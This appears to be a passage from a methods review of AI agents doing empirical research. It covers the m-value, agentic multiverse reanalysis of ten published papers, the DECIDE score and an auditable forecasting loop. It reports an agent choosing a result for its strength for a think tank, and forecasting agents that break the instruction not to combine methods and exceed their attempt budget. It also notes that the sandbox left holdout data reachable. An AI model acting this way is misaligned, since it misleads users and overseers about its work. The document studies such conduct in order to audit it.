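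The reviewers' individual verdicts agreed only modestly. The high pass rate partly explains this. If two reviewers each passed 80 per cent of analyses at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time, so measures that subtract chance agreement can give a low score even when reviewers usually agree. But some analyses that one expert accepted seemed seriously flawed to another.

The reviewers could not detect selection. They received a summary of the question, data, outcome, exposure, sample, controls, model and standard errors. The published examples do not include the estimate, the agent's persona or any of its other 99 models. Reviewers had to judge whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable approach, and were told that choosing a different measure, sample or model was not a mistake. A reviewer who followed these instructions would pass an analysis that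 regressed welfare support on either the stock or the flow of immigrants.

The pass rates therefore show that most of the chosen analyses were defensible, at least after another agent had repaired their inference. They do not show that experts looked for bias and failed to find it. A reader of the final report could likewise judge whether a model was defensible, but not whether an agent chose it in advance or picked it from 100 for its negative estimate. The code would not help in this experiment, because the researchers told the agents to leave every other model out of the final script and to write no comments.

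Scores may be more informative than a pass or fail. In the human study, other participants rated each research design on a seven-point scale without seeing the results. According to Borjas and Breznau, moderate teams scored 0.35 standard deviations above the average, anti-immigration teams 0.03 above it, and pro-immigration teams 0.33 below it. The raters may have preferred conventional designs, which are not necessarily the most accurate.

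### The m-value

If reviewers cannot see the other analyses, they could at least be told where the reported one falls among them. The m-value, short for multiverse value, does this. Let t₀ be the reported result, usually a z-score, and let T be the result of an analysis path drawn at random from a collection Π of sound analyses of the same data. Then

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

One probability is the share of the collection at or below the reported result, and the other is the share at or above it. The formula doubles the smaller share because a result can be unusually low or unusually high.

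An m-value measures how often a different analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the one reported. A p-value measures how often new data would give such a result under the same analysis if there were no effect. A result can therefore have a tiny p-value and a small m-value if it is strong under one specification but few others give anything like it. The researchers call such a finding "analysis-fragile".

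Until now, the main difficulty was obtaining the collection of analyses. People rarely record what they tried, and writing out every defensible path by hand takes a long time. The researchers' method, Agentic Bootstrap, uses agents to produce the collection:

1. A language model reads the question and writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents work under each persona and save every specification they fit. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000.
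3. A reviewer removes specifications with major errors, which left 4,392.
4. A program finds the position of the reported result in this collection and calculates m.

If 66 of the 4,392 specifications have a z at least as negative as the reported one, the share in that tail is 1.5 per cent, and m is twice that, or about 0.03. The researchers give an example with this m-value, in which a human team in the anti-immigration group reported an effect of −0.35 with a z of −12.2. Taken literally, the estimate means that a one-point rise in the immigrant share lowers support for welfare by 35 percentage points, so a three-point rise would eliminate it. The m-value correctly marks the result as unusual, but a reader could have rejected it on common sense alone.

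The middle 95 per cent of the agents' z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and any result outside that range has an m-value below 0.05. The equivalent range of effects was 0.040 wide, while the average confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide, so the choice of analysis created far more uncertainty than sampling did. Each run cost about $1.68, so the whole collection cost around $100. Anyone can reuse the collection to check further claims about the same question and data.

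Because the range leans towards negative values, the m-value is stricter with positive claims. It flags a result with a z of 3 but accepts one with a z of −5. That is reasonable if sound analyses of these data also tend to find negative values. If the range leans that way only because the agents prefer certain measures, the m-value judges other people's results by the agents' preferences.

### Do unusual results show selective reporting?

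The researchers calculated m-values for 897 results that 42 of the human teams had reported. An m below 0.05 means that a result falls in the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of the agents' collection, so if the human results were random draws from that collection, 5 per cent would have an m that low. Instead, 13.5 per cent did, or about 121 results. Among statistically significant results, 40 per cent of the humans' and 16.7 per cent of the agents' had an m below 0.05. The researchers consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting.

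The human results could also be unusual because people approach the question more broadly than agents do. About a fifth of the 897 human specifications, or roughly 179, used types of model that the agents never tried. That is more than the 121 flagged results, so these models could in principle account for all of them. In the market experiment with GPT-5.2, agents also mostly produced a narrower range of results than human teams.

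If both sets of z-scores follow bell curves with the same centre, but the human curve is 31 per cent wider, then 13.5 per cent of human results will fall outside the agents' 95 per cent range without any selective reporting. This simple model isn't a complete explanation, because it predicts that about 5 per cent of human results would have an m below 0.01, and the researchers found 1.8 per cent. But it shows that one cannot tell from the 13.5 per cent figure alone whether people reported selectively or the agents' collection is too narrow.

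Another possible cause is standard errors that are too small. The researchers screened the agents' specifications for faulty inference but used the human teams' results as submitted. Immigration is measured by country and year, so the roughly 1,400 respondents surveyed in each country and year all have the same value. If their answers have a correlation of just 0.01, treating them as independent makes the standard error almost four times too small. A z of −3.1 then becomes about −12, close to the example with an m of 0.03. A team could make this mistake without trying several models or preferring any result.

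Gunsilius and colleagues point out that m also depends on the choice of personas. Suppose someone adds an extremely anti-immigration persona that produces 1,000 more specifications, 100 of which have a z at or below the reported one. The tail now contains 166 of 5,392 specifications, and m rises from 0.03 to 0.06. The claim is no longer unusual at the 0.05 level, though neither the data nor the analysis has changed. A stricter or more lenient reviewer could also change m, since the review removed about a quarter of the specifications.

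The 4,392 specifications provide less information than the same number of independent ones would, because each agent built on its own earlier models. If the specifications were independent, the m-value of 0.03 would have a standard error of about 0.004. With 73 specifications per run and a correlation of 0.1 between specifications from the same run, the standard error would be about 0.01, and a 95 per cent interval for m would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.05. The researchers account for correlation within runs by resampling whole runs when they calculate uncertainty.

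They do not seem to make the same allowance for the human results. Their test of whether the human m-values depart from the expected pattern gives p-values of about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ for the two camps, but it treats the 897 results as independent. The median team in the full study submitted 12 models, and a tenth of the teams submitted 36 or more. Four teams that each submitted 36 models could have produced all 121 unusual results. The number of teams with unusual results would be easier to interpret.

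The researchers accept that an m-value only has meaning relative to a stated collection, and that other prompts, personas or models could give a different number. They recommend using a fixed procedure and publishing it with the result. As a check, they rebuilt the collection with Codex and GPT-5.4. For the human results, the m-values from the two collections had a rank correlation of 0.93 and fell on the same side of 0.05 in 93 per cent of cases.

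This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one developer's model. It is weaker evidence that the collection is wide enough. An m-value depends on how far a z-score lies from the middle of the collection, so two collections with similar centres will rank results similarly even if both are too narrow. The 7 per cent disagreement also means that about 63 results changed category, about half the number that the original collection flagged. A more direct test would be to have human experts write specifications without choosing among the results, then count how many of their results the agents' collection flags as unusual.

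A result can also have a large m-value even though the agent selected it for its strength. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to find the most compelling result for a pro-immigration think tank. The agent tried six outcomes, all with negative estimates, and chose support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Its z was −2.63. About 12 per cent of 811 analyses from 60 runs under pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts were at least as negative, giving an m of 0.23, so the result was ordinary by that standard. The selection multiplier for the same analysis, 2.42, did reveal the selection.

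## Testing ten published papers against their alternatives

The m-value shows where a reported result falls among analyses that agents produced by exploring freely. Free exploration is wasteful because most agents rediscover the same few options, as the 150 agents did with the market data. In November 2026, Gao and Xiao proposed agentic multiverse analysis, in which one agent lists the decision points behind a published result and another decides which options are defensible. A program then estimates the results for combinations of those options. They tried the method on ten published papers. It gives the share of alternative analyses that support a paper's conclusion, but that share depends heavily on the agent that rates the options.

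### From a published estimate to a grid

The method starts from a paper's data and code. One agent records the headline result, usually the first column of the main table, and a person checks the record. Seven other agents then carry out the remaining steps.

1. The reproducer recalculates the published estimate from the data. Work stops if the new figure is more than 15 per cent off. For all ten papers it matched almost exactly.
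2. The brainstormer lists every fork it can find, without judging the options. It found 138 to 266 options per paper and had to tie each one to a named variable or file.
3. The validator rates every option valid, questionable or invalid. It then picks the four to eight forks it considers most important and combines their options into a grid of roughly 100 to 250 specifications. It also states in writing how to calculate the p-values.
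4. The implementer writes and runs a program that estimates every specification in the grid.
5. The reviewer checks the program against the validator's instructions and recalculates three random specifications. Serious errors go back to the implementer.
6. The commentator looks up what the authors wrote about the choices that most threaten their conclusion, and reruns any check they described.
7. The reporter writes the report, in which a program has to generate every number.

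The validator applies Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria for specification curves (fit with the claim, statistical validity and no duplication) to both the alternatives and each paper's original choices. For example, it rejects a regression that adjusts for something the treatment could have changed. Across the ten papers, it rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.

The validator chooses the method of inference before any estimate from the grid exists. As with preregistration, this keeps the results from influencing the choice of test, but it does not ensure that the validator picks the right one.

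### Why no agent checks its own work

An agent that has misunderstood a task will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it checks the result. The pilot also showed that agents imitate work they have seen instead of evaluating it. Gao and Xiao therefore give each job to a separate agent, and the brainstormer never sees the validator's ratings. An agent's statement that it has finished a task does not count as evidence, so each step has to leave a file that another agent or a program can inspect.

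The reviewers found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 less serious but still major errors. Most were ordinary programming mistakes, but two could have produced believable but wrong statistics.

In one case, the implementer labelled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomization test. A real randomization test reassigns the treatment the way the original study did, and counts how often a fake assignment gives an estimate at least as large as the real one. For instance, if whole regions received the treatment, the test has to shuffle regions, because shuffling individual people would usually make the p-value too small.

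In the other case, the true effect contaminated a placebo test. A placebo test applies the method to a fake start date for the policy and should find no effect. If the policy began in June and the test compares the three months before and after a fake date in April, the later months include June, so the real effect distorts the result. The reviewers caught both errors before a person had examined the code.

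A similar repair in one of the ten papers, Paper A, shows that reviewing can affect a result. The real policy date fell inside most of the windows around the nearest fake dates, so the agents moved the fake dates further away. The p-value for the median estimate fell from 0.09 to 0.035. The repair was sensible, but the implementer had already run its program, and the reviewer had instructions to compare its own calculations with the results file. A choice made at this stage can therefore depend on the data.

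As with the market data, separate agents can share blind spots when they run on the same model. The brainstormer, validator and reviewer all ran on Claude Opus 5, and the implementer ran on Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model.

### Three rates

Gao and Xiao summarize each grid with three figures. The sign-consistency rate is the share of specifications whose estimate has the published sign. The survival rate is the share that have the published sign and also a p-value below 0.05 under the validator's chosen test. The invalidation rate belongs to a single fork:

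invalidation rate = highest survival rate among the fork's options − lowest survival rate among them

In Paper A, 58 per cent of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome survived, compared with 2 per cent of those that used an alternative definition, so the fork's invalidation rate is 56 percentage points. The paper's statistical significance therefore depends on its definition of the outcome.

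The survival rate measures something different from the m-value, which *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) introduced. A result can be typical of its grid even if few specifications reach significance, as long as the reported specification is also not significant.

### Results for the ten papers

The papers came from the archive of a leading management journal and covered information systems, finance and applied economics. Gao and Xiao keep them anonymous. The grids contained 1,755 estimates in total. Two papers have two rows each because the agents scored two sets of results separately.

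| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survival | Choice singled out in the agents' report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Control variables |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Level at which standard errors are clustered |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Level at which standard errors are clustered |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | Analysis subsample |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | Analysis subsample |
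| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Using already-treated units as comparisons |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | None |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Sample cleaning, and a test for few clusters |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Randomization test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Adjusting for earlier trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Placebo test |

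Survival can never exceed sign consistency, because a specification needs the published sign to survive. The size of the gap is what matters. In Paper C, 95 per cent of the estimates had the published sign and the median was about 1.2 times the published figure, yet only six of 176 survived. Paper C clustered its standard errors at a finer level than the areas that received the treatment, which treats people in the same area as more independent than they are. Clustering by area raised the p-value of the published specification from below 0.001 to 0.15. The agents' results therefore differed from the published result in the certainty of the effect, and hardly at all in its direction or size.

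Paper E is the only one in which most estimates had the opposite sign to the published estimate. The published estimate came entirely from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment, and the sign reversed without those comparisons.

Each assessment cost between $28 and $96 (median $56) and took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time. The ten survival rates are not an estimate for published research in general, because Gao and Xiao drew only five of the papers at random. They chose three others while building the system and two for their subject matter.

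### A subsample that the treatment could change

Paper D studied the effect of a policy change on two outcomes. It based part of its interpretation on a subsample that the validator rated invalid. Membership in the subsample depended on a choice people made after the policy began, so the policy could have changed who was in it.

Suppose 100 workers in the wage survey take the training course and 100 do not. In each group, 50 earn $20 an hour and 50 earn $30, and the course has no effect on anyone's pay. But it leads 25 of the lower-paid workers who took it to quit. An agent that keeps only people who are still employed will compare an average of $26.67 with an average of $25 and report a gain of $1.67, which comes entirely from the lower-paid workers leaving. In the code, this step might be a single line that removes missing wages, and it would look like routine cleaning.

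Another problem with the subsample in Paper D was that it removed nearly all the observations of treated units after the policy began. Without the subsample, 75 of 96 specifications survived for the first outcome. Only seven of 96 survived for the second, and the paper's own full-sample estimate for that outcome was not significant. The agents therefore supported one of the paper's findings and rejected the evidence for another. A single survival rate for the whole paper, 43 per cent, would have hidden this difference.

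### A cleaning rule and the 0.05 threshold

Paper G depended on a cleaning rule. Its treatment applied to only a few entities, and the agents found a problem in how the paper constructed its sample. To keep the paper anonymous, Gao and Xiao do not describe the rule, but they report what happened when the agents tried several defensible fixes.

The validator chose a wild cluster bootstrap to compute p-values. This method randomly flips the signs of the regression's errors, one whole cluster at a time, and re-estimates the model many times to see how large an estimate chance alone could produce. It is usually more reliable than ordinary clustered standard errors when there are few clusters. The p-value was 0.033 with the published sample. Each correction raised it above 0.05, to between 0.051 and 0.098.

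The conclusion held with the original cleaning rule and failed with every alternative, but the evidence changed much less than this suggests. A p-value of 0.033 corresponds to a z-score of about 2.13, and the corrected p-values correspond to z-scores between 1.65 and 1.95. With ordinary clustered standard errors, all the corrected p-values would have been between 0.020 and 0.047, so overturning the result took both a different cleaning rule and a stricter test.

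Gao and Xiao found that the published texts barely discussed or did not mention some influential choices, including a cleaning rule and a selected subsample. In five of the ten papers, the authors made a specific claim about robustness that their own data did not support. In one, they wrote that clustering at the level of treatment made no difference, but every headline result lost significance when the agents tried it. Choices that authors explained and defended tended to hold up better.

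### What the survival rate can get wrong

The survival rate counts every specification once, however similar it is to the others. Suppose four of ten specifications support a conclusion, and someone adds ten slight variations on one of the four. Survival rises from 40 to 70 per cent without any new evidence. The real grids also contain duplicates. Paper A's 216 specifications produced only 191 distinct estimates, and Paper E's 108 produced 96. Removing exact duplicates reduces the problem but leaves the near-duplicates.

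A fork that no agent lists cannot affect the rate. The validator's ratings also affect it, since an option rated invalid drops out of the grid and one rated questionable may stay in. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of how people respond when they see alternative analyses, warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a meaningful effect. A strict validator reduces this danger, but if it wrongly rejects the authors' best specification, a sound result may look fragile.

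The chosen test can also make a true effect look fragile. Suppose a policy applies to one region out of ten, and the validator requires a randomization test. There are only ten ways to choose one region, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, and no specification could pass, however large the effect. Paper D came close to this problem. Its test used 50 fake policy dates and could not give a p-value below 0.02, and two other models judged that the paper had too few treated and untreated units for any p-value to be informative.

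If a true effect is twice its standard error, a test at the 0.05 level detects it about half the time. If the required method makes the standard error one and a half times as large, the average survival rate would be only about 27 per cent, even if every specification estimated a real effect correctly. Because the specifications share the same data, the rate in any one study could easily be close to zero. A low survival rate with consistent signs may therefore mean only that the study was too small.

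A high survival rate can also be misleading. In Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications survived, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment. Their results agreed because they shared a flaw, probably a pre-existing difference between the groups.

### How far another company's model agreed

Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure on all ten papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to find out how much the assessments depend on the model. They matched the options in their original grids with the new model's options by hand, which gave 334 pairs. The two models gave the same rating to 221 of these, or 66 per cent.

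Only 17 of the 113 disagreements were between a rating of valid and a rating of invalid. The rest involved a rating of questionable. However, the comparison leaves out options that only one model listed, which makes the two lists look more similar than they were.

The models agreed on 74 per cent of the options for estimation, such as which regression to use, but on only 60 per cent of the options for preparing the data, meaning what to measure and whom to include. This difference makes sense because textbooks give fairly definite advice about estimators, while the right sample or outcome depends on the research topic.

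Gao and Xiao judge that the two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For three of the other four, the models disagreed about which test to use. Survival in Paper H was 0 per cent under the randomization test that the first validator required and 38 per cent under the bootstrap that GPT-5.6-Sol preferred. For Paper D, the figure for the main outcome fell from 78 per cent to zero. The models gave opposite answers even though both had fixed their tests in advance, so neither can have picked a test to suit the results.

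The two grids gave different results for the remaining paper, Paper I, because GPT-5.6-Sol did not list one fork, the adjustment for an existing difference in trends between the groups. The original grid made that adjustment in every specification, and 10 per cent survived. Without it, 46 per cent survived. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, which would have caught the omission.

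Even on the six papers where the verdicts match, the two models' results agree less closely than the verdicts suggest. Paper J's survival rate was 47 per cent with one model and zero with the other, and the verdicts match only because the failed placebo test led Gao and Xiao to distrust the 47 per cent. For Paper F, GPT-5.6-Sol tested only the secondary analysis. The verdict on a paper can be more stable than its survival rate, so a reader should not treat a difference between, say, 10 and 30 per cent as meaningful.

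### The same method on 324 finance papers

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied a similar procedure to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, such as changes in trading rules. On average, 68 per cent of a claim's specifications had the same sign as the published result, and 25 per cent had both that sign and a p-value below 0.10, the study's criterion for supporting the claim.

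The low average partly reflects missing data and code. The agents found these for only 20 papers and had to rebuild most of the datasets from the original databases. They reproduced just 42 per cent of the main estimates, and where they failed, the number of observations was usually off by more than 1 per cent. Average support was 41 per cent for claims that the agents could reproduce and 14 per cent for the rest. A result may therefore look fragile because an agent guessed the paper's sample rules wrongly. The agents had the same difficulty with the immigration study.

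For every fork, Gao and Xiao calculated the gap in support between the most and least favourable options. They compared it with the gap they got after shuffling the option labels, which shows how large the gap would be if the choice made no difference.

| Type of choice | Average gap | Average gap with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | 18 points | 4 points |
| Definition of the outcome | 17 points | 4 points |
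| Sample construction | 10 points | 3 points |
| Treatment of outliers | 7 points | 2 points |

The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice in more papers than any other type of choice. Outlier rules mattered less on average but may have mattered a great deal in a few papers. In 16 per cent of the papers, a single choice decided the result, meaning that at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and no more than a tenth did under another.

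The study also suggests that ordinary robustness tables look reassuring because they usually change only one choice at a time, which shows the most favourable part of the grid. Among reproduced claims, 81 per cent held under the authors' own specification. That figure is below 100 per cent mainly because the validator often required a stricter test than the authors had used. After one change, 64 per cent of specifications supported the claim, and after three or more, 47 per cent did.

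Gao and Xiao ran each paper once with one validator, so they do not know how much these figures would change in a second run. Using only options rated valid, without the questionable ones, hardly changed average support. Restoring authors' choices that the validator had excluded raised average support from 23 to 26 per cent among the papers affected. The validator was therefore somewhat strict with the authors' choices, but its exclusions do not explain most of the low support.

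### DECIDE: a score for each decision

A list of invalidation rates can miss a fork that matters only in combination with another. Suppose one outlier rule supports a conclusion only when wages are in logarithms, and another supports it only when they are in dollars. Each rule supports the conclusion in half of the specifications, so the fork's invalidation rate is zero, even though switching the rule always changes whether the conclusion holds.

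In October 2026, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, proposed a measure called DECIDE that detects such combinations. It compares specifications that are identical except for one decision. The standard version has two scores:

total score = average, over all settings of the other decisions, of the variance across this decision's options

main score = variance, across this decision's options, of the average over all settings of the other decisions

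The total score measures how much a decision changes the result when everything else stays fixed. The main score measures how much it changes the average result. The difference between the two scores comes from interactions, in which the effect of one decision depends on another.

Suppose an agent estimates the percentage effect of the training course in four ways.

| | Wages in dollars | Wages in logarithms |
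|---|---|---|
| Keep outliers | 8 | 4 |
| Drop outliers | 2 | 4 |

Dropping outliers matters a lot for wages in dollars, but not at all for logarithms, which shrink extreme values.

1. With wages in dollars, the two outlier options give 8 and 2. Their average is 5 and each lies 3 away from it, so the variance is 9. With logarithms, both options give 4 and the variance is 0. The total score for the outlier rule is the average of 9 and 0, which is 4.5.
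2. The average estimate is 6 with outliers and 3 without them. The variance of these two averages, and hence the main score, is 2.25.
3. The interaction accounts for 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, half of the outlier rule's total score.

The same steps give the choice between dollars and logarithms a total score of 2.5 but a main score of 0.25. This choice determines whether the outlier rule has any effect, but an analyst who looked only at averages would conclude that it barely matters.

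DECIDE scores a combination by varying several decisions together and holding the rest fixed. Here, varying both decisions covers the whole table, which has a variance of 4.75. The main scores account for 2.25 and 0.25 of that, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 2.25.

When the grid contains every combination, the main score divided by the total variance equals the R-squared that Gao and Xiao used in their pilot. Every option appears equally often in such a grid, so the popularity of one option can't make a choice look less important than it is, as it could in the pilot.

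### DECIDE on five multiverses

Researchers usually rank decisions by fitting another model, such as a regression, that predicts each specification's result from its choices. Rewolinski and colleagues object that this adds needless error, because a multiverse already contains every result. They built an example in which switching either of two interacting decisions always changes a model's accuracy by five percentage points, while switching a third always changes it by four. A regression without interaction terms gave the first two decisions an importance of zero. The methods based on random forests, a common kind of prediction model, also ranked the third decision first. Only DECIDE's total score correctly ranked the two interacting decisions above the third.

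They then applied DECIDE to five existing multiverses. Two were the fertility and hurricane studies from the early work on multiverse analysis, and three were about whether teenagers' use of technology is related to their well-being.

| Multiverse | Specifications | Decision with the highest total score | Share of that score from its main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 210 | How to code relationship status | 88% |
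| Hurricane names | 1,728 | Type of model | 45% |
| Teenagers, US risk behaviour survey | 372 | Measure of technology use | 79% |
| Teenagers, US Monitoring the Future survey | 40,966 | Measure of technology use | 80% |
| Teenagers, UK Millennium Cohort Study | 20,004 | Measure of technology use | 21% |

In four of the five, the most important decision was how to build a variable. The fertility result supports the original reanalysis, which had traced much of the instability to the coding of relationships. But the definition of fertile days scored 0.087, almost as high as the coding of relationships at 0.089.

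In the hurricane study, the choice of which of the deadliest storms to exclude ranked second. Whether to use the logarithm of storm damage ranked third by total score but had almost no main effect. Like the use of logarithms in the wage example, it mattered only in combination with other decisions. The choice between a scale and a yes-or-no measure of a name's femininity ranked last, although femininity was the subject of the study.

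The methods disagreed most about the UK data. Regression ranked the measure of well-being first, DECIDE ranked it a close second, and a random-forest method gave it almost no importance. Most of the measure's effect came from interactions, which regression and the random-forest method had trouble capturing.

No one knows the correct ranking for real data, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested stability instead. They fixed one decision, recalculated the scores and checked whether the other decisions stayed in the same order. On the fertility data, the average rank correlation was 0.91 for DECIDE's total score, 0.88 for the random-forest equivalent and 0.65 for regression. On the hurricane data, the figures were 0.86, 0.85 and 0.69. In the US risk behaviour survey, regression was slightly more stable than DECIDE.

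This is weak evidence that DECIDE is more accurate. If one decision matters only in combination with a second, fixing the second should change the first one's score, so a good measure should not be perfectly stable. The stronger argument is that DECIDE calculates the scores directly from the results, without a second model that might fit badly. The regression for the hurricane data, for example, explained only about half the variation.

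Because an average can hide a rare but large loss, DECIDE also has a worst-case version, which replaces the variance with the range and the average with the maximum. In a simulated multiverse of 4,096 specifications, one decision caused a large loss of accuracy in only 32. The average version ranked that decision last of twelve, while the worst-case version ranked it first. The worst-case version may be more useful for an agent's cleaning rules, since a rule that is harmless in most datasets can ruin an occasional one.

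DECIDE scores also depend on the options in the grid. Adding an absurd outlier rule would make the outlier decision look more important, and a fork left out of the grid gets no score. A high score shows that a decision affects the result, but not which option is right. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that agents could use the scores to warn users about fragile choices. An agent would first have to run every combination, which takes seconds for a small regression but could take days for data as large as the market experiment's seven billion rows. The researchers propose estimating the scores from a carefully chosen subset of specifications, but have not yet tested this.

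## A forecasting search with a complete log and a locked evaluator

A multiverse analysis reconstructs an analyst's options after the work is finished, but an agent can record each option as it tries it. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applied this idea to agents looking for better forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The logs list all 661 attempts the agents made in three searches. All three searches beat a standard benchmark on the data they used, but one did worse than the benchmark on later data.

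### Four files and a loop

The European Central Bank regularly asks professional forecasters to predict growth, and Shin used the predictions of 23 of them. A simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. In 2019 Francis Diebold and Shin proposed a method called peLASSO, which drops some forecasters and moves the weights of the rest towards equality. Two settings control how strongly it does each. Diebold and Shin beat the average by 7 per cent, but they chose the settings knowing the outcomes. They gave no rule for choosing them in advance, so the agent had to find one.

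The setup has four files:

- **The instructions** state the goal, the rules and a budget of about 200 attempts.
- **The script** turns the forecasts available at a given date into one combined forecast. It is the only file the agent may edit.
- **The evaluator** runs the script for 65 quarters, from late 2000 to 2016, and returns its root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. The agent may not change it.
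- **The log** has one row for each attempt.

Shin adapted this design from autoresearch, an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. Each search used Claude Code with Opus 4.6, started from the simple average and repeated the same steps:

1. The agent reads the current script and the log of earlier attempts.
2. It edits the script and saves the new version.
3. It runs the evaluator and reads the score.
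4. It adds a row to the log. This comes before the next step so that an interruption cannot erase a failed attempt.
5. If the score improved, it keeps the new version. Otherwise it goes back to the previous best.

These are three consecutive rows from the third search, with the agent's own descriptions:

| Attempt | RMSE | Status | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4692 | keep | pelasso(lasso,avg) LOO CV B=0 |
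| 3 | none | crash | pelasso(lasso,avg) LOO CV B=1 – zero variance error |
| 4 | 1.9556 | discard | pelasso(lasso,eridge) 2D LOO CV coarse 30pt grid |

"LOO CV" stands for leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a setting by predicting each past quarter from the others. Attempt 2 used it to choose one setting and improved on the simple average's score of 1.5043. Attempt 4 tuned both settings together and did much worse. Over the three searches, the agents kept 149 attempts and discarded 504, and eight crashed. An ordinary paper might have included only the three final scripts.

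### Rules that a program can check

The evaluator enforces one rule directly by giving the script only the current forecasts and earlier outcomes when it forecasts a quarter. Other rules are easy to check afterwards, by comparing file versions to see whether the agent edited anything besides the script and by counting rows to see whether it kept to its budget. Shin's setup did not prevent such breaches, and the searches ran to 232, 228 and 201 attempts. The data file was also on the same computer, so a script could in principle have read later outcomes from it. A stricter version would run the evaluator on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

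Even a script that follows the date rule benefits from hindsight. The agent keeps whichever script has the lowest error over all 65 quarters, so it may choose a method for forecasting 2003 partly because it suits 2015. The score from the search therefore overstates how well the method would have done at the time.

No simple program can check whether an agent followed the instruction "Do not try to combine with other methods". Any script that returns a forecast gets a score, whatever method it uses, and an agent that breaks the rule benefits if the error falls. The instructions were also inconsistent, because an agent that had run out of ideas was supposed to try "combining previous near-misses" or "more radical approaches".

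### How the agents left the assigned method

All three searches began by tuning peLASSO and ended with different approaches. The first ended up using forecasters that a selection method chose consistently under slightly different settings, and it gave far more weight to those with the smallest recent errors. The second dropped peLASSO, ranked forecasters by past accuracy, took the median of the best ones and corrected for the latest error. If the latest median was one percentage point too high, the script lowered the next forecast by 0.8 points.

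The third search stayed closest to the task. At attempt 113 it was still averaging over different settings of a peLASSO-like method, with an RMSE of 1.3202. By attempt 138 it was mixing in forecasts from another method, and the RMSE had fallen to 1.2533. The final script gave that method a weight of 30 per cent. The March version of the paper counts only the first two searches as having drifted beyond the task, but this mixture also broke the instruction not to combine methods.

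The successful searches tested whether any combination of these forecasts could beat the simple average. They did not produce a good rule for tuning peLASSO, although a reader who saw only the final scores might think they had. Shin also tested intermediate scripts on later data, and the one closest to the original method, with settings chosen by cross-validation, did 2.7 per cent worse than the simple average. Finding a combination that beats the average may be more useful to a central bank than a tuning rule, but the 2019 problem remains unsolved.

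### The test on later data

After the searches ended, Shin assembled a holdout, a set of data not used in the searches, covering the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025. The table shows each method's RMSE divided by the simple average's RMSE over the same period, so a value below 1 means the method had a lower RMSE than the simple average. The p-values are one-sided and apply to the full holdout.

| | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 | p-value |
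|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 | 0.177 |
| Second search | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.127 |
| Third search | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 | 0.852 |
| Average of the best subset of up to six forecasters, from the 2019 study | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.240 |

On the holdout, the second search's advantage shrank from 49 to 19 per cent, and the first's from 14 to 5.5 per cent. The third search had looked better than the first but did worse than the simple average. Its added method was probably responsible, since two earlier versions without it scored 1.005 and 1.020. The second search's correction for recent errors worked much better, lowering its score from 0.990 to 0.811.

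The evidence for the two successful methods is weak. If the second search's method were no better than the simple average, a result at least this favourable would occur about 13 per cent of the time (p = 0.127). That method was also the best of three, and if none had an advantage, the smallest of three independent p-values would be 0.127 or lower about a third of the time. Shin notes that the test has little power with so few quarters, so a real improvement could easily fail to reach significance.

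The pandemic makes the holdout even less informative than its 36 quarters would suggest. The simple average had an RMSE of 2.979 over the whole period and 1.120 without 2020, so the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87 per cent of its total squared error. Comparisons over the full holdout therefore mostly reflect how well each method forecast that year. The ranking of the three searches stays the same without 2020, which is somewhat reassuring.

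### Why the agent must not see the holdout

If the agent had received a holdout score after every attempt, it would have kept changes that happened to suit those 36 quarters. This is adaptive overfitting, in which an analyst uses earlier results on a dataset to decide what to try next and so fits chance patterns in the data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated it with random numbers. The experiment used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50 per cent accuracy. The simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then combined 500 of these variables into a prediction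 that scored over 63 per cent on the holdout.

The prediction was worthless even though the analyst had confirmed every variable on data outside the training set. A short calculation explains the size of the error. About 32 per cent of the variables pass the threshold in each set by chance, and half of those that pass in both have matching signs, which leaves 10,000 × 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 500 variables. Their correlations with the holdout labels average about 0.015. One such variable alone would raise holdout accuracy to only about 50.6 per cent. Combining 500 of them strengthens the signal relative to the noise by a factor of √500, to about 0.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63 per cent.

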